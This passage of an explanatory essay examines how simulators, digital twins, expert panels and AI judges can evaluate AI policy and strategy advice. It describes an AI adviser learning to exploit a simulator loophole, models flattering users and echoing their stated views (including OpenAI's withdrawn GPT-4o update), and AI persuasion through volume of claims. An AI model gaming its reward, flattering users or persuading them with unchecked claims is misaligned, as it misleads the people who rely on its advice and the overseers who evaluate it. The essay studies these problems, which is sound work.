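5. Run the same 20 quarters again with the tax cut and nothing else changed.
6. Repeat both runs many times with different random events, and average the difference.

A simulation's result depends on its rules, as a wargame's does. If real households would save most of a tax cut, a model in which they spend 90% of it will exaggerate the cut's effect.

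### Tax rates learned in a simulation

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to find good policies this way. It simulated a tiny economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A simulated government taxes their income and shares the revenue equally. Both the agents and the government learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. The agents' reward rises with income and falls with work, while the government's reward is based on a measure of social welfare.

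The researchers first used a simpler economy where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez already gives the best tax rates. The learned rates closely matched those rates. In the house-building economy with four agents, the learned taxes beat Saez's by 8% on a measure that gives more weight to poorer agents, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

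The choice of measure also changed how other policies ranked. Saez's taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on the first measure, but often lost to them on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking assumes people take only the actions the model allows. Zheng and colleagues' agents can't move abroad, for example. The researchers said their results were not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), gave the same warning about its own results.

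### The Lucas critique

People change their behavior when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behavior can mislead. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976.

Suppose a consultant earns 80,000 every year, and the government introduces a tax of 10% on income up to 50,000, 50% on income from 50,000 to 100,000, and 10% on anything above that. A model fitted to old tax records predicts that the consultant will pay 20,000 a year, or 40,000 over two years. But the consultant can send some invoices late, and so earn 30,000 one year and 130,000 the next. The tax is then 3,000 plus 33,000, so the government gets 10% less than the model predicted. Old records would not show this, because under the old tax nobody had a reason to do it.

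High earners in the AI Economist learned the same trick on their own. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that their approach isn't subject to the Lucas critique. This is true only of responses that the program makes possible, such as delaying income in a simulation that has tax years. Simulated taxpayers can't hire lawyers unless the simulation includes them.

Their simulation also shows how an adviser with good data could recommend the wrong tax rates by relying on a standard estimate. Saez's formula requires a measure of how strongly people's income responds to tax rates. A standard analysis of the simulated tax records gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because agents affect each other. When the most skilled builder paid more tax, they bought less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who sold these materials earned less.

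The problem grows with the size of the policy change. A model fitted to years in which a tax moved between 20% and 22% may predict the effect of a 23% tax well, but a government is more likely to need advice about a 40% tax.

### Three ways a simulator can be accurate

A simulator can match past data, match the effects of policies, or rank policies correctly, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a government is choosing between job training and a tax cut to reduce unemployment. The top row of this table shows what would really happen.

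| | Unemployment with no new policy | Effect of training (points) | Effect of tax cut (points) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 6.0% | −0.6 | −0.8 | tax cut |
| Simulator A | 6.0% | −1.5 | +0.2 | training |
| Simulator B | 6.0% | −0.75 | −0.70 | training |
| Simulator C | 7.5% | −1.2 | −1.6 | tax cut |

Simulator A matches past data perfectly but is badly wrong about both policies. Simulator B estimates both effects to within 0.15 points but ranks the policies in the wrong order. Simulator C overstates unemployment and doubles both effects, yet it would lead the government to the better policy. Its exaggeration of that policy's benefit still matters if the tax cut is expensive.

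### Forecasting Austria's economy

Economists usually start with past data because they have plenty of it. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the approach to a 1974 model by Bergmann that reproduced US economic statistics from 1967 to 1970. It calls a 2023 model by Poledna and colleagues the most influential so far. That model represents the Austrian economy at full scale, and its out-of-sample forecasts were competitive with those of standard economic models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tested a newer model on 38 countries. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, the newer model predicted consumption well, but neither it nor an older model predicted investment well.

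Good forecasts don't show that a model's agents behave like real people. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a much simpler model of Austria than Poledna's. It needed roughly 183,000 times fewer steps of simulated behavior and still produced competitive forecasts. The two models have very different behavioral rules, but both use data on what each of 64 industries buys from the others. The paper concludes that these data, rather than the rules, account for most of the accuracy. If so, two models could forecast equally well and still predict different effects from a tax cut, because those effects depend on behavioral rules that the forecasts barely test.

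### The models behind Britain's COVID-19 policy

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published simulations of the COVID-19 epidemic with and without measures such as isolating patients and closing schools. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* explains that the team adapted an existing influenza model and modelers at the time filled gaps in the data with assumptions drawn from other viruses. According to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, the results led Britain and the United States to start considering full lockdowns. The same review praises the model's detail and its use of the best data then available, but criticizes its simple picture of who meets whom and its unclear description of how some measures worked.

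The projection without any measures can't be checked against what happened, because governments did act, but the models could still be partly tested. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* proposes going back to earlier policy changes and running the models with real data on how much people moved around. If the models then predict illness well, their description of the disease is probably sound, and any error in the original forecast came from misjudging people's behavior. The models should also do at least as well as a simple projection of the existing trend, a comparison that SAGE, the scientific group that advised the British government, never ran.

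The British government relied on simulations without knowing whether they could beat a much simpler method. That doesn't mean the advice to lock down was wrong. In March 2020, Britain had no earlier lockdowns to test the model on, but by the time the government was deciding whether to lift restrictions in July 2021, there had been several policy changes to test it on.

### Language models that answer as particular people

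Researchers can use a language model to predict people's behavior instead of writing rules for it. To test a message about vaccination, for example, they describe a person to the model, show it the message, and ask how that person would answer a survey question. They repeat this for hundreds of descriptions, then again without the message. The difference between the two average answers is the message's predicted effect.

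In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, covering 476 effects and 105,165 people. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

However, predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still get their size wrong. The economist Steve Bickley points out that in the version *Nature* published in 2026, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A message predicted to raise support by 4 points would then raise it by about 2, so a campaign that needs 3 points to justify its cost would be a mistake. The model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

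Predicting who responds is harder than predicting the average effect. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, such as a message working on one group but not another.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to make simulated people more individual. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then answered questions as each of them. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information about each person:

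| Information given to the model | Answers on social attitudes that matched the person's | Size of experimental effects compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 8.2 times |
| Interview | 69.4% | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 4.9 times |

People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations' 72.8% is impressive. But across only five experiments, even the best simulations exaggerated the effects nearly fivefold. The extra information also didn't help predict choices in games played for real money, where the simulations did no better than guessing that each person would make the average choice.

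Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success. They built "digital twins", simulations of specific people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. On a measure of accuracy where random answers score 62.9%, the twins scored 74.8%, and simulations based only on demographics scored 74.6%.

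These results can be reconciled. Park and colleagues asked mostly about social attitudes close to what people had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues used older models and asked about newer subjects, such as hiring algorithms. Questions about a new policy will often be more like those Peng and colleagues asked.

### Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether simulated people who give realistic answers also respond realistically to an intervention. It used an experiment that tried 11 ways to change attitudes and behavior on climate change among 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small, older language models predicted people's answers with errors only 7% larger than those of ordinary statistical models, but their errors on the effects of the interventions were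 more than twice as large.

Part of the problem was that the models linked belief and behavior too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. A government using that simulation would overestimate how much an information campaign changes what people do.

Training on real responses can make simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers. Given Li and Ji's results, that improvement alone doesn't show that a simulator is better for judging policies.

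### Checking predictions against many experiments

Testing a model's predicted effects directly requires experiments whose results were not in its training data. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, but these came from well-known economics research that could have been in the training data.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoided this by using results released after each model's cutoff. The models forecast each study's effects from the researchers' plans, without simulating individual people. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Five of the six models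 also estimated their uncertainty well, with between 75% and 83% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

This is good evidence that AI can forecast the effects of policies that researchers test in trials. But Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, so AI may be less accurate on a decision like leaving a trade bloc, which has no such plan.

The best substitute for a missing outcome so far comes from tax records. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) predicted what people who joined job-training programs would have earned without the training. Their "twins" are statistical predictions from the earnings histories of millions of similar people, not answers from a language model. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with those from 37 randomized trials. Their typical error was $2,073 a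 year, slightly less than the trials' own $2,126, because the trials had far fewer people.

The method can also show when an old trial is out of date. A trial of the program Year Up United in 2013 and 2014 found a gain of $9,627 a year, and the method predicted $10,116 for those years. But it predicted a gain of $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 and $12,000 for those who joined in 2017.

Estimates with an error of about $2,000 can separate excellent programs from useless ones, but they can't reliably rank programs of similar quality. If the errors for two programs are independent, their estimates have to differ by about $5,700 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Chetty and colleagues also warn that the error applies only to similar training programs. In another field, researchers would need new trials to measure it. Chetty and colleagues cite a study of Facebook advertising in which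 a comparable method was badly biased, because Facebook chose who saw each ad using information the researchers didn't have. A board deciding which firms to buy also has information that outside researchers lack.

### How an adviser learns to exploit a simulator

An AI adviser trained against a simulator can give bad advice even if the simulator is very accurate. Suppose the adviser searches 1,000 tax plans for the one with the highest simulated gain. The simulator is exactly right about 990 of them, and the best of those would gain 5 million. The other 10 have a loophole that real taxpayers would use but simulated taxpayers never do. The simulator shows a gain of 16 million for each of these 10 plans, so the adviser recommends one of them, which would actually lose 4 million.

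Averaged over all 1,000 plans, the simulator's error is just 0.2 million. But any adviser who tries one of the 10 flawed plans will recommend it:

| Plans the adviser tries | Chance of recommending a flawed plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

If a simulator has a loophole that rewards bad advice, more training raises the simulated score and makes the real advice worse. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the adviser can learn to exploit the loophole without being aware of it. An AI trained on simulated hindsight runs the same risk when its simulator is wrong.

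Li and Ji found a related effect when choosing how to prompt their models. They chose using only people who had received no intervention, as would happen before a real policy. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the worst case, the error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Another prompt improved the estimates in 8 of 9 comparisons, but it would not have been selected for realism.

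Evaluators should mainly check the plans the adviser recommends. In the tax example, checking 50 random plans would miss all 10 flawed ones about 60% of the time. A tax lawyer who read only the winning plan might find the loophole in an afternoon. A second simulator would help too, unless its designers had left out the same behavior.

### Correcting simulated outcomes with real ones

Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in 2023, can use a small number of real outcomes to correct a large number of simulated ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains when the method helps.

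Suppose a government simulates 10,000 people's support for a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average is 62. It also surveys 100 other people and simulates the same 100. Their real answers average 52 and their simulated answers 60. The simulation was 8 points too high for them, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54. In general, with Y for a real answer and Ŷ for a simulated one, the estimate is

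(the average of λŶ over the simulated group) + (the average of Y − λŶ over the surveyed group).

The weight λ ranges from 0, which ignores the simulation, to 1, the value used in the example. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The correction removes the simulation's average error, but the estimate becomes more precise only if the simulation can tell which people will answer higher or lower than others. With n real answers, N simulated ones and a correlation of ρ between the two, the variance falls by at most ρ²/(1 + n/N). For the government's survey, that means:

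| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Largest fall in variance | 100 real answers become worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 505 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found, 10,000 simulated people are worth about four real ones. When Wang and colleagues used digital twins to estimate the effects in 12 experiments, the median correlation was only 0.028 after they removed the average difference between the experimental groups. In one experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins would have saved the researchers no interviews because the correlation was 0.003, even though the effect was similar in size for the twins (0.94 standard deviations) and the people (0.76). *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps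 researchers decide how to split a budget between real people and predictions.

The correction also fails if the cases with real outcomes differ in kind from those without them. Take the adviser who backed 60 projects. The decision-maker adopted 40 of them, and 30 of those (75%) succeeded. Suppose a simulator predicts an 85% success rate for the adopted projects, 10 points too high, and 60% for the 20 rejected ones. Subtracting the same 10 points gives 50% for the rejected projects and about 67% for all 60. This is right only if the simulator overestimates both groups by the same amount. If the decision-maker turned projects down because of a weakness that the simulator leaves out, the rejected projects' success rate would have been below 50%.

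Adopting a few rejected projects at random would show how large the correction should be. A foundation could do that with small research grants, but as with decision markets, it isn't an option when a bad choice would do serious harm.

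## Can experts or AI judges grade a recommendation from its text?

An evaluator with no real or simulated outcome to check can still judge advice by reading it, even when it concerns a merger or a war that will happen only once.

### How expert review works

In a blind pairwise comparison, an expert reads two pieces of work on the same task without knowing who produced them, and picks the better one. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabeled work, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, because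 graders may have recognized some models by their style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

In 2025, GDPval graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

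These scores measure the quality of documents. A grader can see whether a market analysis follows the instructions and is internally consistent, but not whether a company that relied on it made money. GDPval also gives the AI all the context it needs, and leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on knowledge nobody has written down. A board's choice of strategy usually depends on both.

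*The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GDPval scores with how much businesses use OpenAI's models. Across 19 kinds of department, the correlation between a new model's gain on GDPval and the growth in use was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Heavy use also wouldn't prove that the models' work led to better decisions.

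Evaluators can also grade with a rubric, a list of criteria the work should meet. A rubric for strategic advice might require the advice to state the goal, compare at least two alternatives, give probabilities for the main risks, and identify what evidence would change the recommendation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test called GDP.pdf, in which an AI judge applies a rubric to answers about long documents and passes only those that meet every criterion. This standard is strict, since an answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. Another of the company's tests, AA-Briefcase, compares models in pairs on rubric results, analysis and presentation, then combines the comparisons into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players.

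A rubric makes the evaluator's standards explicit, and graders can score more consistently with one than by general impression. But an adviser can meet the criterion "compares at least two alternatives" by including two that nobody would choose.

### When a panel agrees and is wrong

Reliability is how much graders agree with each other, and validity is how often they are right. Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only a second grader.

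In GDPval, two human experts agreed 71% of the time. An AI judge that the researchers trained to imitate them agreed with the experts 66% of the time, so it was almost as good a match for an expert as another expert was. But neither figure shows who was right. If we ignore ties, one of the two experts must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their average accuracy is therefore

14.5% + (71% × s),

where s is the share of agreed verdicts that are right. Since s could be anything from 0 to 100%, their accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%.

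If the experts made mistakes independently and were right more often than not, each would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time. This is the usual argument for panels, and it fails when the experts make the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose a retailer can either buy a rival or open new shops, and asks five experts which is better. They all read the same file, which shows the rival's sales growing by 10% a year, and all five prefer buying. The file leaves out that the rival's main supplier is about to end its contract. Buying would lose 5 million, while opening new shops would earn 3 million. All five experts are therefore wrong, and asking another 50 to read the same file would make the verdict look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

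An AI judge trained to match this panel would also learn to recommend buying, and its perfect agreement with the experts would look like success. AI judges can also give different rulings on the same case, as Epstein's did when they judged the same wargame moves twice.

### How well experts judge strategy

Choosing between strategies requires some idea of where each would lead, so experts' forecasting record matters. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the classic study, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident,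 which is a reason not to choose a panel by fame.

Tetlock graded experts' forecasts, not their judgments of advice. An expert who can't predict how a war will end may still notice that a war plan has no supply line. But choosing between two competent plans requires predicting what would happen under each, and Tetlock's experts were bad at that kind of forecast.

Two studies have compared AI judges with experts on business strategy. Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had language models and experts rank 60 business models written by AI and 60 submitted to a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used data from a startup accelerator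 and a startup competition. They concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

Both studies used human judgment as the standard. They are good evidence that an AI can replace a panel at a much lower cost, but not that the AI or the panel can pick the businesses that will succeed.

Combining evaluations makes a ranking more reliable without making it much more valid. Suppose any two AI ratings of a plan have a correlation of r = 0.3, and each has a correlation of v = 0.2 with the plan's real value. The average of ten ratings would have a correlation of 0.81 with the average of another ten, which looks very dependable. The correlation between the average of k ratings and the real value is

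v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

For ten ratings that is 0.33, and no number of ratings could raise it above 0.37, because all the ratings share the remaining error, such as a preference for ambitious plans.

### Persuasive advice gets higher ratings

Graders may also share an error because the adviser persuaded them. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. In the three experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change against that of people who had a neutral chat:

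| Persuader | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting its length and speed reduced the number of claims to about 12 and removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

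An evaluator who grades advice right after reading it could be swayed by its argument, whichever option it recommends. Suppose an evaluator would score a proposed merger 50 out of 100 before reading any advice. If an AI arguing for the merger raises that score to 63, and the same AI arguing against it lowers the score to 37, the 26-point gap comes entirely from which side the AI argued.

The participants were members of the public rather than professional evaluators, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so reading a report might have a smaller effect. Knowing more about the issue seems to offer only a little protection, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The AI also led people to give more of their own £1 bonus to charity, raising donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional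 canvassers.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But developers usually collect ratings immediately, when the effect is strongest.

Evaluators can limit the length of the advice, so a longer answer doesn't win by making more claims, and can have someone else check the facts before grading begins. Neither step removes the problem, because the AI with limits still moved people by about 10 points, and an adviser can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

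### Describing the same odds in two ways

Advice can be tested for consistency without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A 60% chance that a treatment will work is the same as a 40% chance that it won't, so an adviser should give the same recommendation whichever way a patient states the odds.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models change their advice when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, and tested each at four different chances of a good outcome. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action. Their answers changed in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

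The models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. When the prompt mentioned failure, at least 92% of the changes were toward caution, either from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Counting only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of these changes, although a patient would probably notice the difference between "I'm not sure" and "don't do it".

Random variation explains little of the effect. In a smaller test with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the two descriptions differed 34.3% of the time. The researchers then tried two remedies:

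| Prompt | Answers that changed with the description |
|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% |
| With an instruction to work out both odds and use them | 22.8% |
| With both odds stated | 6.7% |

Stating both odds reduced the disagreement to about the level of random variation. A developer could automate this by rewriting users' questions before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that stable advice can still be inappropriate. A model that answered "uncertain" to every question would get a perfect score on their test without helping anyone.

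### Responding to odds and stakes

A useful adviser should also change the advice when the odds or stakes change. The standard rule for this in economics is to maximize expected utility. The adviser multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a way to measure how closely an adviser's choices follow this rule when nobody knows the correct answers.

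If option i has expected utility EU(i), the model assumes that the adviser chooses it with probability

exp(α × EU(i)) / (the sum of exp(α × EU(j)) over all the options j).

The number α measures how sensitive the adviser is to expected utility. For two options worth 0.6 and 0.5, it has these effects:

| α | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 100 | almost 100% |

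The evaluator doesn't know the adviser's beliefs or values, so Helzner's method estimates them from the same choices it uses to estimate α. To demonstrate the method, Helzner had two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles with partly unknown odds to take. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are. On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest, and it also fell on the insurance claims. A fall is expected if the method works, because more random answers should follow expected utility less closely.

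Claude showed no clear trend in either task. Helzner doesn't conclude that temperature had no effect, because the insurance test could reliably detect only a trend about 12 times as steep as the one observed. Helzner also doesn't rank the two models by rationality.

The choices gave a much more precise estimate of α than of the adviser's beliefs. The method can also assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims or gambles in a test. It measures how well choices fit the adviser's own beliefs, not how accurate those beliefs are, so an adviser with strange but stable beliefs could get a high α.

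### Consistent advice can still be bad

Suppose a firm could earn 10 million by entering a market successfully, but would lose 5 million if it failed. Staying out earns nothing. The adviser believes that the chance of success is 80%, when it is really 20%. An evaluator who doesn't know the real chance runs four tests:

| Test | Adviser's calculation (millions) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the adviser's odds as an 80% chance of success | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | enter |
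| Describe them as a 20% chance of failure | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | enter |
| Raise the loss from failure to 50 million | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 | stay out |
| Tell the adviser to assume a 30% chance of success | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 | stay out |

The adviser passes all four. But at the real odds, a firm that follows the original advice and enters loses 2 million on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2).

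A second adviser knows the real odds but carelessly tells the firm to enter one time in ten. Following that advice would lose the firm an average of only 0.2 million, yet the first adviser would score better on the consistency tests. The evaluator would have to check the 80% against evidence about the market, such as how often similar firms have succeeded there, to find the first adviser's mistake.

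## Why do advisers tell decision-makers what they already believe?

An evaluator who will never see the outcome and has no outside evidence can only judge advice by comparing it with their own opinion. This gives advisers a reason to agree with the evaluator, even one who isn't vain and wants the truth.

### Paying for agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how employees in a firm come to tell their boss what the boss already believes. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best price for a new product. An employee can research the question, and harder work produces a more accurate estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can encourage hard work only by paying more when the employee's estimate is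 close to the boss's own.

This works well if the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Good research brings the employee closer to the truth, and therefore usually closer to the boss's opinion. But an employee who can pick up hints about that opinion has an easier way to match it.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without performance pay, because employees then have no reason to slant their reports, although they also work somewhat less hard. The model also predicts more centralized decisions, which makes sense if employees' reports mostly repeat what the boss already thinks.

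### How much weight the boss's opinion gets

Suppose an adviser estimates from research that a merger is worth 4 million, and infers from the boss's remarks that the boss would say 7 million. The adviser's research, the boss's estimate and the adviser's reading of the boss each have an independent error with a variance of 1. Before this, nobody had any information about the merger's value.

An adviser who wants to be right should weight each piece of information by one divided by its variance. The research has a variance of 1. The reading of the boss has a variance of 2 as a guide to the merger's value, because it combines the boss's error with the adviser's misreading. The weight on the boss is therefore

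(1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3,

and the adviser says 5 million.

An adviser paid for agreement has to predict the boss's opinion instead. As an estimate of that opinion, the adviser's reading of the boss has a variance of only 1, while the research has a variance of 2. The weight on the reading therefore rises to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and the adviser says 6 million.

| Adviser | Weight on the boss | Advice | Average squared error of the advice | Boss's average squared error after using the advice |
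|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only the research | 0 | 4 million | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wants to be right | 1/3 | 5 million | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Wants to agree | 2/3 | 6 million | 1 | 0.83 |

The last column assumes that the boss knows the weights and combines the advice with their own estimate as well as possible. Without advice, the boss's average squared error would be 1. The adviser who wants to agree reduces that error by a sixth, while one who just reports the research reduces it by half. The adviser who wants to be right reduces it by slightly less than half, because part of the advice is an imprecise copy of something the boss already knew.

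Paying an adviser for agreement also changes what the adviser studies. Perfect research on the merger would cut the average squared gap between the advice and the boss's opinion from 0.67 to 0.5, while knowing the boss's opinion exactly would cut it to zero. If the boss announces an opinion at the start, the adviser can repeat it and skip the research.

### Protecting a reputation

Advisers can have the same incentive even without a bonus, because people judge a source by whether its reports sound right. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news companies that slant their reports toward what their customers already believe. The slant can leave everyone worse off even though the customers are reasoning correctly.

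The same reasoning applies to a board that thinks there is an 80% chance that entering a market is right. It also thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who guesses at random. The board would expect an expert to say "enter" 80% of the time and a fraud to say it 50% of the time. If the adviser says "enter", the board's estimate of the chance that they are an expert rises from 50% to 62%. If the adviser says "stay out", it falls to 29%, or to 9% if the board was 95% sure that entering was right. Once the board learned which option was right, it would judge the adviser by that instead, but it may never find out for a one-off strategic decision.

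*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an honest adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but worries about looking biased. Suppose one in five defense advisers secretly works for an arms maker and always recommends buying its missiles, while honest advisers recommend buying them half the time. A minister who hears "buy" should raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is biased from 20% to 33%, and one who hears "don't buy" can rule out bias. An honest adviser who thinks the missiles are necessary therefore has a reason to say they aren't. In a repeated version of the model, the adviser cares about reputation only because it determines whether the decision-maker will listen next time. If this concern is strong enough, the advice conveys no information.

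### How AI training can repeat the pattern

In RLHF, the rater corresponds to the boss and the rating to the pay. The adviser's research corresponds to what the model learned from its training text and the documents in the prompt, and the wording of the question often hints at what the user thinks. If ratings depended only on agreement, training would push the model toward the 2/3 weight, or toward repeating any opinion the user stated outright, even if the model had no desire for approval. Raters also reward evidence and clear reasoning, so the real weight should be lower.

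Early evidence fit this account. In 2023, Perez and colleagues showed that language models echo users' stated views, and Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often chose well-written sycophantic answers. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes from such findings that training on preferences itself teaches models to seek approval.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that conclusion on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. This table shows how often the model sided with the user:

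| Model | After learning to predict text | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across this and two other tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so a developer who fixed only the ratings would leave much of it in place. But the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their preference training did not use feedback from millions of chatbot users.

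### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

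The GPT‑4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. Within days, OpenAI began rolling it back. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

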